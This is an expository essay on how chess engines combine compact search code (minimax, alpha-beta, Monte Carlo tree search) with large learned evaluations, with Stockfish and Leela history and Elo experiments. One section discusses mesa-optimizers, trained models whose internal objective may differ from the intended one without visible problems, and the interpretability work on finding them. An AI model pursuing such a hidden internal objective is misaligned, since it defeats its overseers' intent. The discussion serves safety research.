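# Simple search loops and the large learned evaluations they depend on

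## The parts of a planning system and the question about them

A chess engine is a program that plays or analyses chess. It contains the exact rules, so in principle it could work through every continuation to the end and pick a move that forces a win, if one exists, but in practice there are far too many continuations. Suppose a game has reached move 20 and would last another 30 moves for each side, with 20 legal moves in each position (a low figure). There are then 20^60 continuations, or roughly 10^78. Stockfish, the strongest engine that runs on ordinary processors, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to its notes for version 18. Programmers can skip most continuations without changing the answer, but even in the best case this only halves the exponent, and searching 10^39 positions at that speed would still take far longer than the age of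 the universe.

So the engine plays out some continuations for only a limited number of moves. Wherever it stops, it calls a function that takes in the position and returns a number for how good it is for the side to move. Then it picks the move whose continuations lead to the best numbers. In today's leading engines, this function is a neural network with millions of parameters, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, and nobody can fully explain how it works. A competent programmer could write the code that plays out continuations and picks a move in an afternoon.

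### Five parts

**Search** is the procedure that generates possible continuations, scores them and uses the scores to pick an action. A *leaf* is a position where the search stops and needs a score. A tree search's number of *visits*, or simulations, is the number of positions it examines before choosing a move.

**Evaluation** is the function that scores a situation without playing it out. Researchers usually call a learned evaluation a value function or value network. The engine does not need evaluation when a continuation reaches checkmate or a draw, because the rules determine the *terminal outcome*, but at move 20 few continuations get that far.

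A **policy prior** is a learned probability for each available action, which the search uses to decide which moves to try first. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind in 2017, gets its prior and its evaluation from the same network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and one number for the expected result. The search then favours moves that have a high probability, a high average value and few visits so far (the next section gives the formula). This lets it examine far fewer positions. AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions per second, while the Stockfish of the time searched 70 million.

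A **world model** is the part of a planning system that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. In chess it is just the rules, so its predictions are always correct.

The **objective** is the rule that determines which final outcomes count as good. AlphaZero's objective assigns −1 to a loss, 0 to a draw and +1 to a win. It has little direct effect on the choice at move 20, because hardly any of the continuations the search examines reach the end of the game. It affects that choice mostly through training, in which the evaluation learns to predict the final outcome from mid-game positions.

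Engines differ in which of these parts they learn and which they get from programmers. Leela Chess Zero ("Leela") is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, and KataGo does much the same for Go. MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero.

| Part | AlphaZero, Leela, KataGo | MuZero | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Hand-written, short | Hand-written, short | Hand-written, with many additions |
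| Evaluation | Learned | Learned | Learned (hand-written until 2020) |
| Policy prior | Learned | Learned | None; hand-written rules order the moves |
| World model | Exact rules | Learned | Exact rules |
| Objective | Given | Given | Given |

### Compact procedures and the long tail

Something is *compact*, in the sense used here, if it takes few rules or parameters to describe relative to the amount of behaviour it produces. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a chess example. One way to play openings well is to memorise a book of the best ones. Another is to use a much shorter program that searches through the consequences of each move and (hypothetically) arrives at the same moves. The program is a compact version of the book, but it is slower because it has to work out the moves each time.

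The *long tail* is the opposite case, in which very many learned regularities each apply to few situations and no short rule summarises them. Stockfish's first neural network shows what this can look like. Its inputs were combinations of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, for example "king on g1, own knight on f3". With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 combinations, each with its own 256 learned numbers. This gives about 10.5 million numbers in the input layer, which matches the figure in cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). The later layers together have 17,500 parameters, so more than 99% of the network is a table of entries, most of which have no effect on the evaluation of any given position.

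In November 2025 the developers went further in this direction by adding inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square, such as a white knight on f3 attacking a black pawn on e5 (change note at NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). The score comes from all the active entries together, passed through the later layers, so a single entry can't be read as a piece of chess advice. A regularity such as "this kind of pawn weakness matters less once the queens are gone" may be spread over thousands of entries.

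### How large the two sides are

A textbook search takes a few dozen lines of code. For each legal move, the program makes the move, runs the same procedure from the opponent's side with the remaining depth reduced by one, and keeps the best result. When the remaining depth reaches zero, it returns the evaluation of the position.

Engines that win tournaments have more than a simple search loop. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which drops a line of play as soon as another line provably makes it irrelevant. Silver and colleagues list many additions to this in the 2016 version. One extends the search until no captures or checks are pending, because the evaluation of that time was unreliable in the middle of an exchange. Another cuts lines by assuming that passing the turn would be worse than any real move, except in positions where that assumption looks unsafe. These additions are also chess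 heuristics, but they are in the search code. So the claim that search is compact holds well for the core procedure and for AlphaZero, but less well for Stockfish.

On the learned side, interpretability researchers have studied a Leela network most closely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes it as a transformer, the same broad type of network used in language models. It has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives its size as about 109 million parameters.

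Leela's newer networks are larger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 191 million parameters for its network, which Leela has used to win several tournaments ahead of Stockfish. That network also has 15 layers, but uses 1,024 numbers per square. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* gives the same width and depth for the 365-megabyte network that the project now sends to engine competitions. Lines of code and parameters are different units, so there is no exact ratio between them, but the search code fits on a page or two, while the parameters would fill many books if printed.

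### How Stockfish's evaluation went from hand-written to learned

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation themselves. In the 2016 Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe, the program first turned a position *s* into a list of features φ(*s*): material, the square of each piece, mobility, pawn structure, king safety, the bishop pair and various others. Each feature had a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score was the weighted sum,

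v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw.

This kind of evaluation is easy to interpret. If the engine scored a bad position highly, a developer could look up which terms had produced the score.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network as an alternative way to evaluate positions. The design came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess) and is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", because the program recomputes only the part of the network that a move affects. According to Stockfish's announcement, the developers trained the network on the evaluations that moderate-depth searches gave to millions of positions. The network thus learned to produce a score immediately that had previously taken some searching.

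Either evaluation could be used with the same alpha-beta search, so the developers' tests compare the two fairly directly. Over 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was about 93 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means an expected score of about 63% against the version with the old formula. In 40,000 longer games, the gain was 89 points. The engine improved even though the network took longer to compute than the old formula, which meant the engine examined fewer positions in the same time.

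Stockfish kept both its hand-written evaluation and the network for three years, until the developers removed the hand-written one in July 2023. According to their note, reproduced as NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up roughly 25% of Stockfish's code. They had kept it hoping to find new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search, but had found neither. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo in each of three tests of 100,000 games. By then the engine used the old formula only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, so the figure shows how completely the network had taken over evaluation, not what decades of human chess knowledge were worth. Version 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written part, and Stockfish's release notes call the result "a fully neural network-based approach".

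The training data has also changed. According to Stockfish's notes, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions for version 19, from September 2026, and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Leela searches differently from Stockfish, using a Monte Carlo tree search that builds its tree through repeated visits. Stockfish therefore now uses some of what Leela's network has learned, but with a different search.

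### The question

If AI systems in general plan with a short algorithm like those in chess engines, could researchers predict what a system will do, and judge whether it is safe, by finding and understanding that algorithm? Or does the large learned evaluation that the algorithm uses determine both?

Stockfish's history gives some support to each answer. Somebody who had read all of its search code in July 2020 would have understood how the engine combines scores, but could not have predicted many of its moves a month later, when the scores came from a new evaluation. Yet every version plays to win, and an observer who knew only that could predict the result of a game against a human amateur. The answer therefore depends largely on whether safety requires predicting particular actions or the outcome they bring about.

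The question matters most to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks. Much of their concern goes back to a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines a *mesa-optimizer* as a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training selects only for good performance, so this internal objective can differ from the one the programmers intended without causing visible problems until circumstances change.

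The worry is about a network that learns to run a search of its own. AlphaZero's tree search is not an example, because programmers wrote it and placed it around the network. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect learned search in some tasks, which is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search is a compressed form of the complicated policy it produces. Their examples include chess, Go and shogi, which have an enormous number of positions but, they write, a single high-level strategy that works across all of them, "heuristic-guided tree search". The tree search is compact, but the heuristics in an engine like Leela take up a hundred million parameters or more.

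If a network did contain a compact search, interpretability researchers might find it, read off its objective, and perhaps *retarget* it, which means giving it a different objective without retraining the rest of the system. NicholasKees and janus point out that retargeting is easy to picture in a hand-written search, where the target has a clear form and a known place. In Monte Carlo tree search, they say, the target is an evaluation function. But in Leela that function is a large network, so a researcher who found it would still have to understand what is in it.

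There may also be no compact search to find. NicholasKees and janus acknowledge that transformers may rely on "a giant bag of heuristics". *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues for something close to this. It compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to move and must rely mostly on instincts shaped by years of careful calculation. The main technical reason is that the input passes through each layer of a transformer only once. To repeat a search step, the network would have to learn it again in each of several layers, which seems a wasteful use of limited space.

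In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of *look-ahead*, computation about future moves that affects the current choice, inside Leela's network with the outer search switched off. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which search would require. Sandmann and colleagues then asked whether an algorithm found inside a network actually determines the network's output.

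Chess engines are useful here because their programmers have kept the search separate from the network. Researchers can replace either one, or give the search more time, and measure what changes. In a language model, nobody yet knows where the division between search and evaluation would be, or whether there is one.

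## How a short search loop turns stored evaluations into a move

### Minimax and alpha-beta

The textbook search described earlier is called *minimax*, and it underlies Stockfish and most older chess engines. The program passes scores back from the leaves towards the current position, keeping the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is to move. This assumes that each side will choose the move that gives it the best chance of winning. Plaat (1996), in *RESEARCH & RE-SEARCH*, compares the procedure to a human player looking a few moves ahead.

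Suppose the program can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the search stops after the reply. The search then has four leaves, and the evaluation scores each one from 0 (the program is losing) to 1 (the program is winning).

| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, with a retrained evaluation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

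To score A, the program makes the move, tries the first reply and gets 0.6. It takes that reply back, tries the second and gets 0.3. The opponent would choose the second reply, so A is worth 0.3. The same steps give B a value of 0.2. The program therefore plays A, although B leads to the best of the four leaves.

Suppose a developer retrains the evaluation, and the score of the 0.2 leaf rises to 0.4. B is then worth 0.4, so the program plays it. The search code, the rules, the objective and the other three scores have not changed. Raising the 0.6 leaf to 0.99 instead would have made no difference, because the opponent would never allow that position. In plain minimax, the value of a move is always the score of one leaf, the one at the end of the line that both sides would choose. The program has to compare the leaves to find it.

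*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with less work. Once the program has scored A at 0.3, it only needs to check whether B is worth more. If it looks at the 0.2 leaf first, it can drop B at once, because the opponent can hold B to 0.2 whatever the other reply leads to. If it looks at the 0.9 leaf first, it has to examine both. The name comes from two limits the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score the side to move can already be sure of (0.3 here), and beta is the score above which the opponent would avoid the position. The savings depend on trying good moves first, and the best case, which halves the exponent, needs a near-perfect order throughout the tree. According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish uses the results of a shallower search to order the moves for a deeper one, and keeps records of which moves worked well elsewhere in the tree.

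### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo have no fixed search depth. Their Monte Carlo tree search starts with only the current position in the tree and adds roughly one position per visit. On each visit, the program first moves down through the tree it has built so far. At every position on the way it selects the move with the highest value of

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

The symbols mean the following:

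- Q is the average value that earlier visits returned for this move, from the viewpoint of the player who would make it.
- P is the policy prior for this move.
- N is the number of visits to the position so far.
- n is the number of those visits that went to this move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second half of the formula counts.

When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position. The network then returns a value for the position and a prior for each move. The program backs the value up along the path it took, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. If a move had three visits with an average of 0.4 and the new value is 0, its average drops to 0.3. The sign of the value flips at each step because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

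When the search reaches its visit or time limit, the program plays the move with the most visits from the current position. Choosing the move with the highest average would be riskier, because an average over one or two visits may rest on a single wrong evaluation. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search looks at more replies.

The second half of the score shrinks as a move collects visits and slowly grows while the visits go elsewhere, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. Older versions of the method had no prior. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) gives the formulas with and without one. In the older formula, an unvisited move has an infinite score, so the program must try every move in a position once before trying any twice. With 30 legal moves, that takes 30 visits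 to look one move ahead and about 900 to look two ahead. With a prior, the program can use the same 900 visits to explore a few long sequences of moves.

Because Q is an average, every leaf below a move affects the move's value, whereas in minimax a single leaf determines it. This difference affects how evaluation errors spread. It shrinks as visits increase, because a growing share of them goes to the best replies. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that in games like chess this kind of search approaches the minimax value in the limit.

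### How long a low prior delays a good move

The limit may be far off, and how far depends heavily on the prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a recent account of building an AlphaZero-style program on a single eight-GPU machine, uses c = 1.5. Suppose we use the same value, and a decent move has a prior of 0.6 and returns 0.5 on every visit, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. A better move would return 0.8, but the search hasn't visited it yet and its Q starts at 0. We ignore all other moves to keep the arithmetic simple.

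At first all N visits go to the decent move, so its score is 0.5 + 0.9√N/(1 + N). If the better move has a prior of 0.1, its score is 0.15√N. The two scores are equal, at about 0.69, after about 21 visits, and the program then tries the better move for the first time. If the prior is 0.001, the better move's score is 0.0015√N, and the program doesn't try it until after about 112,000 visits.

The first visit isn't enough, because the program plays the move with the most visits. The better move still has to overtake.

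| Prior of the better move | First visit after about | Most visited after about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 visits | 45 visits |
| 0.001 | 112,000 visits | 225,000 visits |

At 80,000 positions per second, AlphaZero would need about three seconds for 225,000 visits, so it would find this move in a tournament game. But during training it used only 800 visits per move, and in this example a move would then need a prior of at least 1.25% to get a single visit. The same problem occurs deeper in the tree, where each position receives only a share of the visits. If the opponent's winning move is a surprising reply on move three, and the search reaches that position 1,000 times, a reply with a prior of 0.1% gets no visits.

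The exact figures depend on small design choices. In Braun's program, unvisited moves start from a reduced version of their parent position's value rather than from 0. If that made the better move start at 0.3, its first visit would come after about 10 visits with the higher prior and about 19,000 with the lower one. Schrittwieser and colleagues increase c with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to more than 3 by the 112,000th, so the move with the 0.001 prior gets its first visit earlier, after about 44,000. Under either scheme, the first visit still takes well over a thousand times as long to come with the low prior as with the high one.

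### Exact rules in AlphaZero, learned predictions in MuZero

AlphaZero's world model is the exact rules of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways its search uses them: to get the next position after each move, to remove illegal moves from the network's prior throughout the tree, and to detect when a game is over. When a line reaches the end of a game, the search backs up the true result instead of the network's value, so the objective enters the search directly. For example, if the network rates a position as lost but a line from it ends in checkmate for the program, the search backs up +1 for that line.

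MuZero replaces all three uses with learned functions. The first turns the current position, along with some of the moves before it, into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The second computes the next hidden state from a hidden state and a move. The third computes a prior and a value from a hidden state, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. The search runs much as before, using a version of the same selection score, but it moves through hidden states instead of chess positions.

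MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to record where the pieces are, because training penalises only wrong predictions of the move choice, the value and the reward. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the current position, where it can check which moves are legal. Further down the tree, it relies on the network having learned that illegal moves never happen.

MuZero's board-game search also treats the end of the game like any other position. It can continue past checkmate, and it always uses the network's predicted value, which training pushes to stay the same once the game has finished. If that prediction is wrong, a program like this could search all the way to a forced mate and still misjudge it. During play, the rule that defines a win affects MuZero's moves only through what the network has learned.

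In practice, the learned model was good enough for long searches in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero and AlphaZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the programs' searches in training, and MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which used the game's actual rules. Longer searches helped much less in Atari video games, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model.

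### Self-play training

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters. The program plays games against itself, running an 800-visit search for every move and choosing moves in proportion to their visits. For each position it stores two things: the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and value v to reduce

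(z − v)² − πᵀ log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is the squared gap between the actual and the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the visit shares. The program plays its next games with the updated network, and the cycle repeats. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran it for 44 million games, which took nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

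In the earlier example, the better move had a prior of 0.1 but would have received about 90% of the visits after 800 visits. Its training target is therefore about 0.9, and the network learns to give it, and moves like it in similar positions, a much higher probability. The prior now stores what the earlier search had to work out, so the next search of such a position begins with the better move and can use its visits to look further ahead.

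The move with a prior of 0.001 gets no visits in 800, so its target is 0, and training would push its prior even lower. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position during self-play, so that the search occasionally visits moves it would otherwise skip.

The evaluation stores search less directly. Its training target is the result of a game in which both sides searched before every move. A value of 0.7 therefore estimates how well the player to move will do if both sides keep searching, which nobody could work out by applying the rules to the position once. Some systems tie the evaluation more closely to search. Braun mixes a small amount of the search's own value into the training target and, when a game reaches the maximum length, uses a final search to replace the result. Stockfish's first network learned directly from search scores.

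By Braun's figures, the training run used an estimated 100 billion search visits to produce a network of 6.32 million parameters, or about 16,000 visits per parameter. Most of these visits probably added nothing new to the network, but someone who ran the short search loop with an untrained network would have none of what the training did add.

Training is also how a one-line objective shapes a network with millions of parameters. The objective sets z, which is the value target for every position in every game. Changing a draw from 0 to −1 would alter only one number in the code. But if the developers then retrained the program, the new network would have to score all kinds of drawish positions as nearly lost, such as those with bishops on opposite colours or a king that can't escape repeated checks. Its priors would change too, since the search would start to avoid lines leading to those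 positions. Without retraining, the change would affect the search only in lines that actually reached a draw.

Real systems differ in what their evaluations estimate. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, estimated the probability of winning because its version of Go had no draws, while AlphaZero estimates the expected result with draws included. Braun trained on softened results for positions far from the end of the game, so that the program would prefer quicker wins, but found no clear benefit.

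### How compact real search code is

Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero search for chess, shogi and Go, with the same settings except for the amount of noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Otherwise, only the rules, the board encoding and the trained network differed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes this as surprising, given how much the games differ. Shogi, for example, has about 10^71 possible positions, compared with 10^47 for chess, and strong programs for chess and shogi had previously relied on methods specific to each game. If one search can play all three at a superhuman level, it can't contain much knowledge about any of them.

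An efficient version takes more code than the formula alone. Braun's search runs many games at once so that the network can evaluate positions in batches. It can also start several visits in the same tree before earlier ones have finished, using temporary markers to keep them from all taking the same path. This saves time but lowers the quality of the search somewhat, because each visit has to choose without the results still pending. These additions make the code longer and the search faster, but they contain no chess knowledge.

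Alpha-beta engines have more complicated search code. Crafty, an older open-source engine, has its main search routine in *search.c*, which is 903 lines long in Debian's copy. In a copy of Stockfish's search code from early 2025, the main function has 21 numbered steps, and the file contains well over a hundred tuned constants. In the four example rules below, depth is the number of half-moves left to search, and scores are in the engine's own units.

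| Rule | What the program does | Numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Razoring | Gives up on the normal search when a position looks hopeless, and resolves only captures and other forcing moves | Applies when the evaluation is more than 461 + 315 × depth² below alpha |
| Null-move pruning | Lets the opponent move twice in a row, and cuts the line if the position is still too good for the opponent to allow | Reduces the depth by 5, plus a third of the remaining depth, plus up to 6 more |
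| Late move pruning | Skips the remaining quiet moves after trying enough others | At depth 5, after 14 moves, or 28 if the evaluation has improved since the player's last turn |
| Late move reductions | Searches moves late in the order less deeply, and repeats the search at greater depth if one looks good | Starts from a logarithmic formula, then adjusts for a dozen or so conditions |

Pure alpha-beta skips only lines that provably can't affect the choice, but these rules also skip lines that are unlikely to affect it. Null-move pruning assumes that a real move is at least as good as a pass, which is only "most likely" true according to Stockfish's *General terms*. The assumption fails when every move makes the player's position worse, which is common in some endgames, so the code turns the rule off when a player has only a king and pawns.

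The rules also tie the search more closely to the evaluation. Textbook minimax needs the evaluation only at the leaves and only compares scores with each other, so doubling every score would not change its moves. Stockfish also evaluates most positions on the way to the leaves, and razoring compares those evaluations with fixed margins such as 461. Doubling every score would therefore change which lines it cuts, and possibly its move. When developers replace the evaluation, they may have to adjust these constants too. The network affects the move both by scoring the leaves and by helping determine which leaves the search reaches.

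Stockfish's developers choose these constants by experiment rather than deriving them from chess theory. They test changes on Fishtest, which plays huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a tuning method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). SPSA nudges many constants at once in random directions, plays the result against a version with the opposite nudges, and moves the constants a little towards the winner. A change normally has to pass one test with fast games and another with slower ones before it becomes part of the engine. Each test continues until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change.

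Many changes are tiny. In May 2026 a developer made one pruning margin vary smoothly with depth instead of using a fixed multiplier. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0630* (2026), the change passed after 208,448 fast games and 208,938 slower ones. The scores correspond to a gain of about 1 Elo point.

Stockfish's developers also remove complications when they can. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250426-2038* (2025) records a change that removed one term from the same pruning rule and adjusted the other constants to fit. The developers ran about 750,000 games to check that this did not make the engine noticeably weaker. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they made the rule depend on a new variable for when the engine is looking for checkmate, partly to keep the engine finding very short mates in a set of 61 test positions.

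Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) reports a developer's January 2020 measurements of how much individual search steps added to the engine's strength. Pruning at shallow depth added about 200 Elo and the pruning rule discussed above about 50, compared with about 170 and 30 in an earlier round of tests. The effect of the second rule also depended strongly on how much time the engine had, so a constant that works well in fast games may not be the best one for slow games.

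Stockfish's search also does a small amount of learning as it runs. It keeps tables of which moves have worked well and uses them to decide what to try first and what to skip. The notes for Stockfish 18 describe a related feature called "correction history". If searches of positions with a shared feature, such as a certain pawn structure, keep giving results below the network's evaluation, the engine lowers its evaluation of other positions with that feature. These tables start from uniform default values and fill up during play.

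Stockfish's search is compact compared with its evaluation, and a programmer can look up what each constant does. But only the results of test games can explain why the razoring margin starts at 461 rather than 440. In that respect, the constant is more like a network weight than a line of the minimax procedure.

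## How much strength comes from search and how much from the learned parts

Most experiments that change only the search or only the network measure the effect in Elo points. A lead of 250 points means an expected score of about 81%, and 400 points about 91%. Elo differences are only meaningful among players who have been rated against each other, and some of the larger claims about chess networks depend on which opponents the rating was based on.

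### Search with random scores

To find out what search can do without any chess knowledge, Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluation with a random number generator. With a search depth of one, their program played at random. Its play improved rapidly as they increased the depth, even though every score at the leaves was still random.

Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, explain this through mobility, the number of legal moves a player has. Suppose move A leaves the opponent with 10 replies, move B leaves 30, and the search stops after the reply, giving each of the 40 resulting positions a random score. Minimax values each move by its lowest score, so the program rejects whichever move leads to the lowest of the 40. Each position is equally likely to have the lowest score, and 30 of them come after B, so the program plays A 75% of the time, although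 the scores contain no information about chess.

One half-move deeper, the program's own number of moves also matters, because the program takes the highest score among its next moves, and the highest of 30 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of 10. So the search tends to choose positions in which it has many moves and the opponent has few. In chess, these are often good positions. Levene and Fenner cite work by Hartmann that found a strong correlation between the number of moves players had and how often they won. Capturing a queen can take away as many as 27 of the opponent's moves, and a check usually leaves only a few legal replies, so the search favours both even with random scores.

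Levene and Fenner prove part of this. They say one move dominates another if, at every later point in the tree, it leaves the opponent with no more choices and the player with no fewer. A search with random scores is then at least as likely to pick the dominating move as the other. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth below a given move have the same number of legal moves, which is only roughly true of real games. Often neither move dominates the other. Even when one does, searching deeper doesn't always make the program more likely to choose it, so Levene and Fenner need further assumptions about good and bad moves to show that depth helps.

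If every position in a game had the same number of legal moves, a search with random scores would choose every move equally often at any depth. Levene and Fenner also describe earlier results by Nau and others on evaluations that are informative but make errors. In uniform trees, if these errors are independent and frequent enough, searching deeper makes the program's choices closer to random.

Search contributes some strength of its own in chess because the shape of the game tree contains some information about who is winning, and minimax uses that information. This depends on the rules of chess. In a game where the player with fewer moves was usually ahead, searching deeper with random scores would presumably make play worse. Beal and Smith's result is also an improvement over random play, which is very weak.

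### Better evaluations with the same search

According to Stockfish's documentation, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network when the developers removed it in 2023. In the removal note on NextChessMove, the developers call the old evaluation "probably the best of its class", so the gap was not due to a poor hand-written evaluation.

When the network first arrived in August 2020, however, the gap was only about 90 points. The network also roughly halved the engine's search speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an online history of the change. Later networks were better, which explains some of the growth from 90 to 250, but the search also changed. In the December 2020 forum thread *Stockfish classical going downhill now*, Pi4Chess and jhellis3 (2020) discuss why the engine seemed to be getting weaker with its old hand-written evaluation. According to jhellis3,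 the network's better scores let the developers narrow the search, and the narrower search didn't suit the old evaluation.

A hobbyist's test fits this explanation. In carldaman and schahmatist's thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, schahmatist reports that Stockfish 16 without its network was only about 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version from before the network, despite three years of further work on the search. Neither forum post is strong evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because Stockfish's pruning rules compare evaluations with tuned constants. The 250 points therefore measure the loss from putting the old evaluation into a search that developers had adapted to the new one, and the loss would probably have been smaller in a search tuned for the old evaluation.

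Leela provides a cleaner comparison. Monroe and colleagues ran the engine with an older convolutional network of 195 million parameters and with their own transformer of 191 million. In 2,000 games at each of three time controls, the transformer was consistently more than 100 Elo stronger. For comparison, they cite a gain of about 46 Elo between Stockfish 16 and 17, which took 14 months of development. The transformer's advantage came from a better design for processing the board, not from more parameters.

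Braun varied both the network and the amount of search. The main network has 6.32 million parameters. Braun also trained a small one, with about 470,000, to reproduce as much of the main network's play as possible.

| Searches per move | Main network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| None (plays the move with the highest prior) | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
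| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed number of positions per move, and most are uncertain by about 50 points either way. Search added 1,593 points to the main network's rating. Half of that came from the first 100 searches, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137 points.

The small network with 100,000 searches was about as strong as the main network with 1,000. In this system, making the network 13 times smaller reduced its strength about as much as cutting the number of searches by a factor of 100. The difference in computing time is less than 100-fold, because a smaller network normally takes less time to evaluate a position.

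### Chess without a search

Braun's network is tiny by current standards, and larger ones play far better without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce the resulting 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest.

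The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. They suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, so the model doesn't have to finish the game. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two pools of ratings may not match. A chess master who looked at the games also thought the model made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more often.

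The model also had some help. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for this. They also found that the model sometimes moved aimlessly in completely winning positions. Its training data scored every forced mate at 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the model could switch from one plan to another without finishing either. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning, Stockfish chose among them. This may not have added much to the rating, but a conventional search took over when the network could no longer distinguish which move made progress.

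*Beyond Search-Imitation* describes these networks as "master" rather than "grandmaster", arguing that the evidence doesn't support the stronger word. Apart from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, their games against humans were all online blitz. Nobody has tested them at classical time controls, where players have hours to think, and ratings on chess websites usually run well above those from official tournaments.

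Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that put their model on the same scale as other programs, with and without search.

| Program | Highest-prior move | Best score after one move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 visits) |
| Leela (2024 comparison) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 visits) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2711 (50 ms per legal move), 2935 (1.5 s per position) |

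Without a tree search, Leela's existing network was stronger than the new model. It had a rating of 2418 when it scored the position after each legal move, and 2292 when it played the move with the highest prior. The first method still involves a small search, since the program tries every legal move and compares the results. Researchers call these systems "searchless" because they don't look any further than that.

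Compared with playing the highest-prior move, a search of 400 visits adds 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, the two older systems. The gap was larger in Go. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported a rating of 3,055 for the raw network and 5,185 for the full program. At a difference of more than 2,000 points, the raw network would have almost no chance of winning a game against the full program.

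Newer networks have raised the level of searchless play. In a tournament with ratings anchored to Ruoss's model at 2299, Monroe and colleagues' Leela transformer reached 2374 by playing the highest-prior move and 2466 by comparing the positions after each legal move. The first method needed less than a fiftieth of the computation of Ruoss's model. *Beyond Search-Imitation* then trained the same transformer further on games played without search, on the theory that a network trained to imitate search might not be ideal for playing without it. The best version gained about 17 Elo. The training was short, but the result gives little sign that the network had much more untapped strength.

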